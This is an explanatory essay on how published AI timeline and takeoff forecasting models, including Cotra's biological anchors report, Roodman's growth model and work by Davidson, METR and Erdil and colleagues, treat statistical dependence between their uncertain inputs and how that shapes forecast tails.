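# How published AI timeline and takeoff models treat dependence between their inputs

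## What it means for a forecast's inputs to depend on each other

An AI timeline model uses assumptions about computing power, research effort and spending to estimate the year in which AI will first reach a stated ability, such as doing all of an AI company's coding. A takeoff model estimates how much longer AI will then take to reach a far greater ability. Forecasters have published several of each since 2020, and some models estimate both.

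Nobody knows the inputs well, so the forecaster gives each one a range of values with probabilities attached. These separate ranges don't show whether finding one input at the high end of its range should change what we expect of the others. Published models deal with this differently, and the choice can change the forecast a good deal, especially the odds of very early or very late dates.

### What the models compute

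Most of these models measure progress in effective compute. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines this as physical compute (the number of calculations that go into training an AI) multiplied by the quality of the software. If better algorithms let one calculation do the work that took ten in 2020, the same chips supply ten times the effective compute. The training requirement is the effective compute that a modeller assumes would be enough to train an AI of the stated ability. Early forecasters based that number on comparisons with the human brain, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The post itself extrapolates AI's results on coding tasks. With either method, the forecast date is roughly the year the largest training run reaches the requirement.

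For takeoff, Davidson estimates the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. This is the increase in effective compute needed to get from the first to the second, divided by the yearly rate of growth, with both measured in powers of ten. Davidson's best guess is that the increase is 10,000-fold, or four powers of ten. In a simple version of the calculation, in which AI doesn't help with the research, effective compute grows by about half a power of ten a year, so the transition takes about eight years.

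Part of that growth comes from better chips and bigger budgets. The rest comes from software, and for that a modeller needs some theory of how research turns into better algorithms. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the standard one to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the law reads:

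S′ = R × S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, S′ is the rate at which it rises, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly good ideas run out. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, which is R divided by S^β. When β is above zero, steady percentage growth therefore takes more and more research effort as S rises. Each doubling of S cuts the percentage gain from a given effort to half of what it was if β is 1, and to about 71% if β is 0.5.

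How much more research input is needed to keep S growing at a constant rate depends on a second number, λ, which measures how well extra staff or money turns into extra effective research. It is below 1 if, for example, added researchers duplicate each other's work. In Erdil and colleagues' version of the law, R is proportional to the research input raised to the power λ. For S to grow at a constant rate, β times the growth rate of S has to equal λ times the growth rate of the input. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort.

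Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through the case in which AI does all the research, so that research labour grows in proportion to S. Progress then fades if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, each doubling of S comes sooner than the last, for as long as r stays there and nothing else slows progress.

### Ranges and combinations

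Modellers use Monte Carlo simulation to turn ranges into a forecast. The computer draws one value for every input, runs the model once, records the result, and repeats this with new draws. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 such runs of Davidson's model. If takeoff takes less than a given number of years in 1,000 of those runs, the forecast probability of that outcome is 10%.

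Drawing "one value for every input" requires a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of values. The distribution of a single input, called its marginal distribution, gives only the probability of each value of that input, and many joint distributions are compatible with the same marginals. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report on engineering risk, describe specifying the dependence as a second step that is perhaps just as important as specifying the marginals but gets much less attention. Software has sometimes encouraged this neglect. van Dorp and Duffey (1999), in *Statistical dependence in risk analysis for project networks using Monte Carlo methods*, complained that most project-planning packages had users enter only marginals, with no warning that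 anything was missing.

The probabilities in an AI forecast mostly express ignorance. The AI Futures Project says in its post that only some of its model's parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Two inputs to such a forecast are dependent if learning the true value of one would change a reasonable person's guess about the other, even if neither causes the other. For example, a forecaster who has underestimated how hard AI research is may well have got several inputs wrong in the same direction.

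### Two delays

Suppose a forecast is the sum of two delays, each equally likely to last 1 year or 9 years. These marginal distributions stay fixed throughout the example, and only the joint distribution changes.

| How the delays go together | Total of 2 years | Total of 10 years | Total of 18 years | First delay divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1/9 (25%), 1 (50%), 9 (25%) |
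| Always agree | 50% | 0% | 50% | always 1 |
| Always opposite | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1/9 (50%), 9 (50%) |

The average total is 10 years in every row, but the chance of being done in 2 years doubles from 25% to 50% when the delays always match. When the delays are drawn independently, a long one offsets a short one half the time, and this effect gets stronger with more delays. With ten delays, the chance that all are short is about one in a thousand if they are independent, but still 50% if they always match. Van Dorp and Duffey warn about this in large engineering projects. When tasks share a risk, independent sampling understates the uncertainty of the whole schedule, and the error grows with the number of tasks.

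Positive dependence narrows the range of a ratio, although it widens the range of a sum. The ratio runs from 1/9 to 9 when the inputs are independent and doesn't vary at all when they fully agree.

AI models contain both sums and ratios. Successive stages of progress add up to a total time, and the growth rates of software, chips and spending add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Takeoff time is distance divided by speed, and r is λ divided by β. The direction of the dependence also matters. In Davidson's model, if human-level AI is easy to build, the distance tends to be shorter and the speed higher. This is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the middle one, and it spreads takeoff times further apart. Because the models have sums inside ratios, it is hard to tell by eye which way a given dependence will shift a forecast.

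Dependence between inputs sometimes barely changes the result. Ferson and colleagues take a textbook calculation of the chance that a pressure tank ruptures, which is about 3.5 in 100,000 if every component fails independently. Adding a plausible mix of dependences between the components hardly changes that figure. When they drop all assumptions about dependence, however, the possible answers range from 3 to 14 in 100,000. In general, they conclude that assuming independence often gets the middle of a distribution about right but the tails badly wrong. This is a problem for AI timelines because many readers most want to know about the early tail.

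### Ways of treating dependence

The simplest treatment is to draw every input independently. Much of its appeal is that it requires no further judgement, but independence is still a substantive assumption. Ferson and colleagues point out that for some pairs, such as the mass and surface area of a component, it would be a better default to assume that the two always rise and fall together.

A shared variable is a quantity that the model draws once and uses in several places. In van Dorp and Duffey's example, four painters each paint one outside wall of a house, and bad weather slows all four. A model that draws the weather first can reasonably draw the four durations independently, given that weather. An AI forecasting model could do the same with a single draw for, say, the pace of chip improvement. The modeller then has to judge only how each input responds to the common cause, but must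 know what that cause is.

Failing that, the modeller can specify a correlation without explaining its cause. Simulations generally use rank correlation, which compares the order of the draws instead of their values. It is 1 if the highest draw of one input always comes with the highest draw of the other, and so on down the ranks. Ferson and colleagues add two quantities with bell-shaped distributions, averages of 10 and 5, and an ordinary correlation of 0.5. The average of the sum is 15 with or without the correlation, but the correlation raises its variance, a measure of spread, from 5 to 7.

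Choosing a correlation coefficient is harder than using it. *Rank and Linear Correlation Differences in Monte Carlo Simulation* (2020) points out that people usually use data to estimate linear correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, but then simulate rank correlation, which is a different measure. A single coefficient also leaves much of the joint distribution undetermined. Ferson and colleagues consider two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25, with zero correlation. The chance that they sum to less than 14 is 12.5% if they are independent, but other joint distributions with zero correlation put it anywhere from 0% to about 40%. A model can also have many pairs of inputs to estimate. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model, which makes 528 pairs, and nobody has data on most of them.

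Where data exist, modellers can estimate the dependence by fitting several parameters to the same observations at once and keeping the combinations that fit. This is useful for λ and β because historical data constrain their ratio, r, much more tightly than either parameter alone. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which has separate terms for efficiency and capability, the data identify only combinations in which λ is divided by β. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, sets λ to 0.4 and r, which is better known, to 1.25, and derives a β of 0.32.

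A λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.32 gives an r of 1.25, and so does a λ of 0.8 with a β of 0.64, so both pairs match that estimate of the ratio. If a modeller forgets this and draws the two parameters independently from those values, half the runs will combine 0.4 with 0.64, for an r of 0.625, or 0.8 with 0.32, for an r of 2.5. Fully automated research fizzles out at the lower ratio and accelerates much faster than the estimate implies at the higher one.

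Forecasters can also mix whole models by giving each one a weight. Every run first picks a model according to the weights, then draws inputs from that model's ranges. This makes the inputs dependent even if each model draws its own inputs independently, because the choice of model acts as a shared variable. In the two-delay example, the "always agree" row results from putting half the weight on a model in which both delays last 1 year and half on a model in which both last 9 years.

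### Why feedback doesn't settle the matter

Feedback is a link inside the model that makes a quantity it computes an input later in the same run. In METR's model, AI takes over a growing fraction f of research tasks as effective compute rises. The human workforce, L, concentrates on the remaining tasks, so labour per remaining task is L/(1−f). This increases research effort, which makes software improve faster and raises f further. Some modellers deliberately leave this loop out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same law of software progress but counts only the computing power spent on experiments as research effort, so AI labour can't speed up progress.

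A model with feedback still needs assumptions about how its inputs depend on each other. The feedback loop only ties quantities together over time, within a single run. Before the run starts, the modeller has to draw β, the speed at which added capability turns into automation, and all the other constants that govern the loop. The loop doesn't determine whether high values of one constant should come with high values of another. Ferson and colleagues make the same point about formulas in general. An analyst can replace a correlation between two quantities with an equation that computes one from the other, but the equation seldom fits exactly, so the analyst still has to draw an error term.

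METR's model includes the feedback but still draws its parameters independently, except for two that become linked through a conversion. A high β and a slow conversion of capability into automation delay the automation of AI research most, and METR concludes that it would take both to push the date past 2036. If, for illustration, each had a 10% chance of landing in the slow part of its range, both would land there in 1% of runs with independent draws, and in 10% if they always went together. They might well go together to some extent if AI research is harder than it looks, but METR's note reports no simulation in which they are correlated.

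## The biological anchors report, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy released a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Epoch AI's summary of the report, *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), describes as AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra treats computing power as the main bottleneck. She estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods and projects how much a developer could afford in each later year. The probability of TAI by 2050, for example, is the probability that a developer can afford the required computation by then.

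The model uses a probability distribution spanning more than 20 powers of ten for the requirement, but fixed curves with no uncertainty for the affordability projections.

### Building the training requirement

Cotra had no direct evidence on how much computation TAI needs, so the report uses six comparisons with biology, called anchors. Two of them count calculations directly. The lifetime anchor starts with the number of calculations a human brain performs between birth and age 32, which Cotra multiplies by about 1,000. The evolution anchor counts the calculations performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumes about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10^4 calculations a second), for 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of 10^41 calculations, or FLOP.

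The other four anchors start with the computing speed of the brain. Cotra's central estimate is 10^15 FLOP per second, which the report raises tenfold for an AI because 2020 designs seemed less efficient than brains. The training requirement is then:

F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the AI performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a network of that size, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI made it better or worse. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty and split the neural network anchor into three versions, with horizons of up to about 17 minutes, up to about 12 days, and up to about 32 years. The genome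 anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but sets P to the number of bytes in the human genome.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Algorithms halve it every | Largest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
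| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | 10% | higher still | – | – |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of how likely each anchor is to be right. If none is right, the model assumes no TAI this century. Before mixing the anchors, Cotra also discounts requirements so low that some company would probably have met them already. Requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the computation used to train the game-playing AI AlphaStar, get a probability of zero, and the discount shrinks to nothing at 10^27 FLOP. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, which Cotra took into account when setting their weights.

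### Which inputs the anchors share

The estimate of the brain's computation affects most of the model. The three neural network anchors and the genome anchor, which together have 75% of the weight, all use the same distribution for F. The lifetime anchor also depends on how much the brain computes. The evolution anchor doesn't, but it reuses Cotra's distribution for how much better or worse AI designs are than brains.

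Cotra would have got the same requirement distribution by drawing the brain estimate separately for each anchor, because a mixture uses only one anchor at a time. Sharing the estimate matters when someone revises it, because the anchors that use it carry at least three quarters of the weight and all shift together.

The dependence between the anchors would matter more if Cotra had combined them differently. Commenters on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a post about a review by David Roodman, discuss the standard Bayesian rule for combining two bell-shaped distributions for the same quantity. The rule averages them, with more weight on the narrower one, and the result is narrower than either. This is valid only if the two estimates have independent errors, but an error in the brain estimate would affect at least four of the six anchors. Cotra's mixture avoids this false precision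 by treating the anchors as rival hypotheses.

Within a neural network anchor, however, sharing does change the spread. Networks of a given type perform a fairly constant amount of computation per parameter, so Cotra gives P the same distribution as F, shifted down by a factor of about 30. If each run uses the same draw for both, the requirement grows as F^1.8, and a tenfold higher F raises it about 63-fold. The standard deviation that F and P contribute, measured in powers of ten, is then 1.8 times that of F alone. With separate draws it would be 1.28 times. Cotra describes the parameter distribution as "identical" but shifted, which fits both readings, although the fairly constant ratio supports using the same draw. In the genome anchor F enters only once, so a tenfold higher F raises the requirement tenfold.

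### Three fixed curves

On the supply side, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onwards. A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of about a million. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After that, spending grows with the economy, at 3% a year. The third trend is algorithmic progress, which lowers the requirement at the rates in the table.

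For the medium-horizon anchor, for example, a $1 billion training run in 2025 buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight powers of ten short of the median requirement. Cheaper hardware closes 0.12 powers of ten of that gap a year, and spending and algorithms close 0.15 each. If algorithmic gains are counted only from 2025, the gap closes after about 19 years, in 2044, or slightly later because spending reaches its cap shortly before then. Once spending and algorithms have both reached their limits, only cheaper hardware and economic growth add compute, at 0.13 powers of ten a year. A requirement ten times higher then delays TAI by about seven and a half years, compared with two and a half before those limits are reached.

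According to Epoch AI, applying the curves to the whole mixture gives about an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Algorithmic progress differs by anchor, which makes supply and demand dependent. The report generally assigns the fastest progress, and the most room for it, to the anchors with the highest requirements, reasoning that a harder problem leaves more to improve. The anchors' median requirements span 13 powers of ten in 2020, but only 10 once every anchor has reached its limit. This shared dependence on the anchor narrows the range of dates, mostly by making the latest ones earlier.

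Within each anchor, though, all the spread in the final dates comes from the training requirement, because the supply trends in hardware, spending and algorithms are point estimates. This is the main complaint of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 critique. Its author had a range of 10 to 100 years in mind before 2020, and the critique argues that the model would hardly narrow that range if it also included reasonable uncertainty about the three trends.

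In the report, Cotra calls these numbers "much more tentative and unstable" than the anchor distributions and encourages readers to enter their own in a template spreadsheet.

### Moving the trends together

Besides the best guess, Cotra published a conservative forecast, which moves the supply trends together towards later dates, and an aggressive one, which moves them together towards earlier dates. The conservative forecast, for example, starts with a $300 million training run in 2025 instead of a $1 billion one. The median date is around 2090 in the conservative forecast and around 2040 in the aggressive one.

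These settings in effect treat the supply trends as fully dependent, but they don't include a probability for each case. The conservative case moves the median by about 40 years and the aggressive case by about 10. Some of this asymmetry probably comes from the slowdown late in the century, when making up each missing power of ten takes far longer.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that provided another set of supply trends. It asked 169 people, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records, about hardware prices, training costs and algorithmic efficiency, among other topics. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the institute, put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and kept its training requirement unchanged.

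| Input or result | Cotra | Median answers | Aggressive answers | Conservative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
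| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

Hadshar's 2.5-year figure for spending summarizes Cotra's curve, which starts with two-year doublings and then slows. The superforecasters expected slower growth in spending and slower falls in hardware prices than Cotra did, but faster algorithmic progress. Their spending forecast made the biggest difference to the result. The comparison is weakest for algorithmic progress because that question covered only a narrow image-recognition task, though Hadshar found that adjusting for this made little difference.

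The aggressive and conservative columns seem to be the closest anyone has come to using outside data to test what happens when this model's inputs move together. Each column sets every input to one end of its 90% confidence interval at once. However, these intervals describe uncertainty about the group's median answer, which is much narrower than uncertainty about the future. Like Cotra's own alternatives, each column is also a single set of fixed curves.

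Nobody appears to have published a comparison that isolates the effect of dependence by drawing the three trends from distributions, first independently and then with a correlation. A rough calculation suggests how much dependence could matter. Suppose each trend's yearly contribution has a standard deviation of 0.05 powers of ten, so that one standard deviation either way changes a hardware halving time of 2.5 years to 1.8 or 4.3. Over the 19 years in the medium-horizon example, the trends' combined contribution has a standard deviation of 1.6 powers of ten if they are independent and 2.8 if they always move together. Ignoring the caps, one standard deviation either way puts the date between 2041 and 2049 if the trends are independent, and between 2039 and 2054 if they move together.

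For the forecast as a whole, the effect would be smaller. The medians of the six anchors, weighted as in the table, have a standard deviation of about 3.5 powers of ten. Adding supply uncertainty of this size raises it to about 3.8 if the uncertainty is independent and about 4.5 if it is fully correlated. Uncertainty about the requirement would still account for most of the spread, but the tails would grow noticeably. One reader of the critique pointed out that the early tail would grow too, so adding uncertainty should increase the probability of TAI by 2030.

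### Links the curves leave out

One trend can also cause another, which a correlation between them wouldn't capture. In Cotra's model, spending growth falls from about 41% a year to 3% when spending reaches its cap, but hardware prices keep halving at the same pace. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* doubted that prices could keep falling that fast. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, factories would absorb all of world GDP by around 2080. The commenter estimated that, to the extent that past progress came from growing investment in factories, holding their share of the economy constant could lengthen the doubling time for computation per dollar from 3.5 years to something like 20. Other commenters replied that newer factories also produce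 far more, and that chipmakers might find cheaper compromises. They disagreed about how much hardware progress depends on investment, a link the report sets to zero.

The critique suggests a link between hardware and algorithms. It gives about an 80% chance that the report's hardware milestones are too optimistic, since prices had recently been halving only every 3.5 years or so. It then argues for similar caution about anything "downstream from hardware progress", potentially including algorithms. The link is plausible because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments. But it also carries a mistake in one input over to the other, and the advice to be more cautious about algorithms turned out badly.

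The report also doesn't model AI speeding up AI research. Algorithms improve at a preset rate however capable AI becomes, even in the years just before TAI. One commenter on Cotra's 2022 follow-up post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, treated this as a temporary simplification, asking whether efficiency was still doubling every 2.5 years "until R&D acceleration kicks in". Davidson's 2023 model added this feedback, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

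Cotra acknowledged that the report also doesn't model outside events that could halt AI research. Cotra thought its estimates of the chance of TAI by early dates were probably too high, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could slow progress. Cotra expected the estimates for late dates to be too low, since by then researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up 2020 methods.

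### The 2022 update

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) shortened her timelines, giving a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. The main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a greater chance that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. These were her overall personal probabilities, not simply the output of a corrected model.

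Some of the inputs also changed. Cotra raised the estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Hadshar lists three reasons: the newest chip was two to three times as powerful as the one in the original estimate, big companies paid only a third to a half of the rental prices Cotra had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Each correction is modest, but all three raise the estimate, and together they increase it almost tenfold. At the original rate of price decline, an increase of that size would take about eight years.

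Cotra's spending forecast moved in the other direction, and she now thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely. The original curve put the largest run at $20 million by the end of 2020, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, cost about $4.6 million, according to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*. Cotra had assumed that unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as public ones, which could explain the difference.

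The update also discussed the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, which found that the data needed to train a network should grow in direct proportion to P, not as P^0.8 as in the original report. In the formula for the neural network anchors, this raises α to 1. If F and P move together, the requirement then grows with the square of F, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate becomes a hundredfold error in the requirement.

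Readers of the update questioned its input for algorithmic progress. One mentioned newer data suggesting that efficiency doubled every year, and by the end of 2022 Epoch AI had estimated a doubling time of about nine months.

### Where the errors were

By 2025, five years of data were available to compare with the original supply trends. John Crox used Epoch AI's figures to check Davidson's model, and Astral Codex Ten applied the results to Cotra's report, which had similar supply assumptions.

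| Growth factor per year | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Over five years, the difference in the last row compounds to a factor of about 230. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of that factor on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson estimated the growth of spending and the fall in hardware prices fairly accurately, but ignored that companies were also training for longer.

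Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. The estimate relied mostly on a study in which the computation needed to match an early image-recognition system halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. This adjustment made the forecast worse, but even the original 16 months implies that efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task, because the easy gains on the image task had already been found while there was still a lot of room to improve at the frontier.

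According to the retrospective, the smaller errors "all shared the same direction" as the big one. One would expect this if the supply trends had a common cause, such as a commercial boom that pays for longer training runs and more research. But the evidence is weak, because three independent errors would all point the same way a quarter of the time. Spending, the input a boom should affect most directly, was also one of those Cotra got nearly right.

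Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got a forecast of 2030 for human-level AI. Cotra's original model had given TAI only an 8% chance of being affordable by then. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten makes the same criticism and adds that distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. Algorithmic progress caused most of the error, so giving it a wide distribution would probably have improved the forecast's early tail more than adding any correlation between the three trends.

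## Growth models fitted to data, 2020 to 2025

Cotra had to judge how the inputs to the biological anchors model depend on one another. Fitting a model to historical data gives part of the answer, because the data favour some combinations of parameter values over others. David Roodman, also of Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of the world economy in this way and described it in a plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

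### Roodman's model of world output

The model has a single variable, Y, the yearly output of the world economy. Over a short time dt, it changes by:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The part in front of dt is the trend. Dividing it by Y gives the trend growth rate, s × Y^B + δ, where s measures how productively the economy reinvests its output and δ is a constant rate of decay or growth. B is the scale effect. If B is zero, the trend growth rate is constant. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and once growth outweighs decay, the trend reaches infinity at a finite date. dW is a new random shock at every step, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

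Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when output was an estimated $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The equation gives a probability distribution for each observation based on the one before it. Roodman used maximum likelihood to find the values of s, B, δ and σ that together make the whole series most probable. The estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half.

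Fitting the parameters together also shows how their errors are correlated. With output in billions of dollars, as in Roodman's data, raising B by its standard error of 0.05 without changing s would make the economy of 2019 grow about 75% faster. That would fit recent history badly, so if the true B is higher than the estimate, the true s is probably lower. For each of 10,000 simulated histories, Roodman draws all four parameters from a joint normal distribution, using the covariance matrix from the fit. Roodman doesn't report a run with independent draws, so we don't know how much the correlations change the forecast. But independent draws would include many versions of the model that are clearly wrong about the present.

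### Shocks and the forecast

The shocks are independent, but their effects carry forward. Each step starts from the previous step's output, so a lucky century leaves a bigger economy, which then grows faster. Roodman imagines someone inventing the wheel a thousand years early and later breakthroughs snowballing from there. Of 20 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't by 5000 CE. Without the scale effect, the same shocks would affect the timing much less, because a good century wouldn't speed up growth in the next one.

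When Roodman's model is run forward from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range covers only uncertainty about the median, so it excludes the extra spread that future shocks would add. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a surge.

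Other versions of the output series, which go back a million years or use yearly figures after 1950, give medians between 2041 and 2060. Errors in the ancient data could also be dependent on each other. Published estimates of early populations rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that researchers copied and adjusted each other's figures, so the agreement isn't much evidence that the estimates are right. To test the effect of a shared error, Roodman multiplied every observation by a factor that falls from about 2.7 for the oldest to almost 1 for the newest. This moved the median only to 2043, and dividing by the same factors moved it to 2050.

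The assumption of independent shocks held up less well. For each observation, Roodman refitted the model to the earlier data and checked where the observation fell in the predicted distribution. If shocks were independent, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles, in no particular order. But output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913. With independent shocks, any three given observations would all be that high one time in a thousand. The four observations since 1990 were all low. Growth seems to have long good and bad spells that the model leaves out, so the model's range of dates is probably too narrow.

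The dates are probably too early as well. Roodman's estimates from the longest series imply trend growth of about 5% a year at the 2019 level of output, but growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation. For most of the last 10,000 years, extra output could increase labour, capital and technology, and each of these increased output in turn. In the demographic transition, people in richer societies began to have fewer children, so more output no longer meant more workers. Roodman's model uses a single B for both periods. If AI can replace workers, extra output could increase labour again, but a fit to past data can't be used to predict when that will happen.

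The forecast therefore gives the probability of a date assuming the equation keeps holding. It doesn't include the chance that the equation is wrong, which Roodman acknowledges.

### Returns to research

Fitting parameters together matters even more for the returns to research, r, which is the ratio of λ (how much extra research input helps) to β (how quickly new ideas get harder to find). If research input and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, a high λ and a high β fit the data as well as a low λ and a low β with the same ratio. We can then estimate r from the data, but not λ or β separately.

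Erdil and colleagues' US data on total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) come close to this case. Between 1948 and 2014, research input and productivity had a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations for estimating λ and β separately by 1 − ρ², so the 67 yearly observations count as only about three.

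Their maximum-likelihood estimates are 5.42 for β (standard error 2.51) and 1.33 for λ (standard error 0.82). To estimate the uncertainty in r, they refitted the model 100 times in a bootstrap, which imitates having many samples of the data. Six of the refits gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, the median r is 0.251, with a standard error of only 0.056.

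Suppose a forecaster ignores the refits, draws λ and β independently from normal distributions with the published standard errors, and discards negative values. The table compares the resulting distribution of r with the one from the joint fit, which is also treated as normal.

| How λ and β go together | Middle 90% of values for r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.05 to 0.99 | about 5% |
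| Joint fit | 0.16 to 0.34 | practically zero |

Independent sampling makes the range about five times as wide. It also creates a one-in-twenty chance that r is above 1, where fully automated research accelerates, though the data don't support this. Specifying a moderate correlation between λ and β wouldn't fix this. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error of r only from 0.19 to 0.14, and reducing it to 0.056 takes a correlation of about 0.95. Drawing r directly is easier, and some simulations published in 2025 do this, using a guessed range.

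The narrow range for r still depends on choosing the right research input. Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence in the US data that their measure of research input affects productivity. A model in which it has no effect fits almost as well (p = 0.13).

Their data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, are better because the research input, the number of tests developers run each day, moves less closely with the program's efficiency. The data can therefore separate λ (0.392) from β (0.476), which gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, the joint fit gives about a 12% chance that r is above 1, while drawing λ and β independently gives about 21%. But the choice of method makes a bigger difference than the dependence. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing gives an r of 2.4.

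Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for each of four other kinds of software. They started with very wide, independent distributions for λ and β, which put r between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability, and updated them on that rate. In computer vision, this narrowed r to between 0.82 and 2.42, but λ could still be anywhere from 0.29 to 6.02 and β from 0.22 to 4.05. The update had made λ and β dependent on each other. A forecaster who drew them separately from their updated ranges would lose most of the information gained about r, because the top of its 90% range would be more than 60 times the bottom, compared with about three times in the joint estimate.

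The median r for these four fields runs from 1.1 for linear programming, a type of optimisation, to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. A forecaster can't use joint estimation to determine which field AI research most resembles. All four estimates also measure research input by the number of people publishing papers, so they could attribute to researchers progress that came from more computing power for experiments.

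### Labour and compute

How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

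If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI that does all the research labour can cause explosive progress on a fixed stock of chips, provided r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and the fixed supply of compute limits useful research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress then explodes only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible. An r of 1.5 therefore leads to an explosion if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

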